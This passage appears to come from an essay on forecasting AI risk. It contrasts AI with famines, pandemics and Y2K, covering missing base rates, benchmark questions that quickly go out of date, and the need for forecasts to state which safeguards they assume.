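Famines, wars and pandemics have happened before, so forecasters can start from at least a rough base rate. Y2K had no precedent, but it had a known date and programmers could test for it beforehand. AI researchers have neither a base rate nor a date. They can test today's models, but the models that worry them most don't exist yet.

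The questions also go out of date much faster. The IPC has used a hunger scale for two decades, whereas an AI test can become nearly useless within a year or two. In December 2024 Cotra and others forecast scores on FrontierMath, when the best model scored 2%. About a week later OpenAI announced a model that scored 24%. Ledger keepers will have to write new questions regularly, which makes it hard to compare one year's accuracy with the next. But AI forecasters get dozens of results a year, so they can find out that they are overconfident much sooner than pandemic forecasters can.

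Forecasting what would happen if nobody responded is harder for AI than for epidemics. An epidemiologist can model an outbreak with no new treatment centres, but a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies try to make AI controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they are told. A forecast that "assumes no safety work" therefore describes a world that nobody expects, so AI researchers should state which safeguards they assume.
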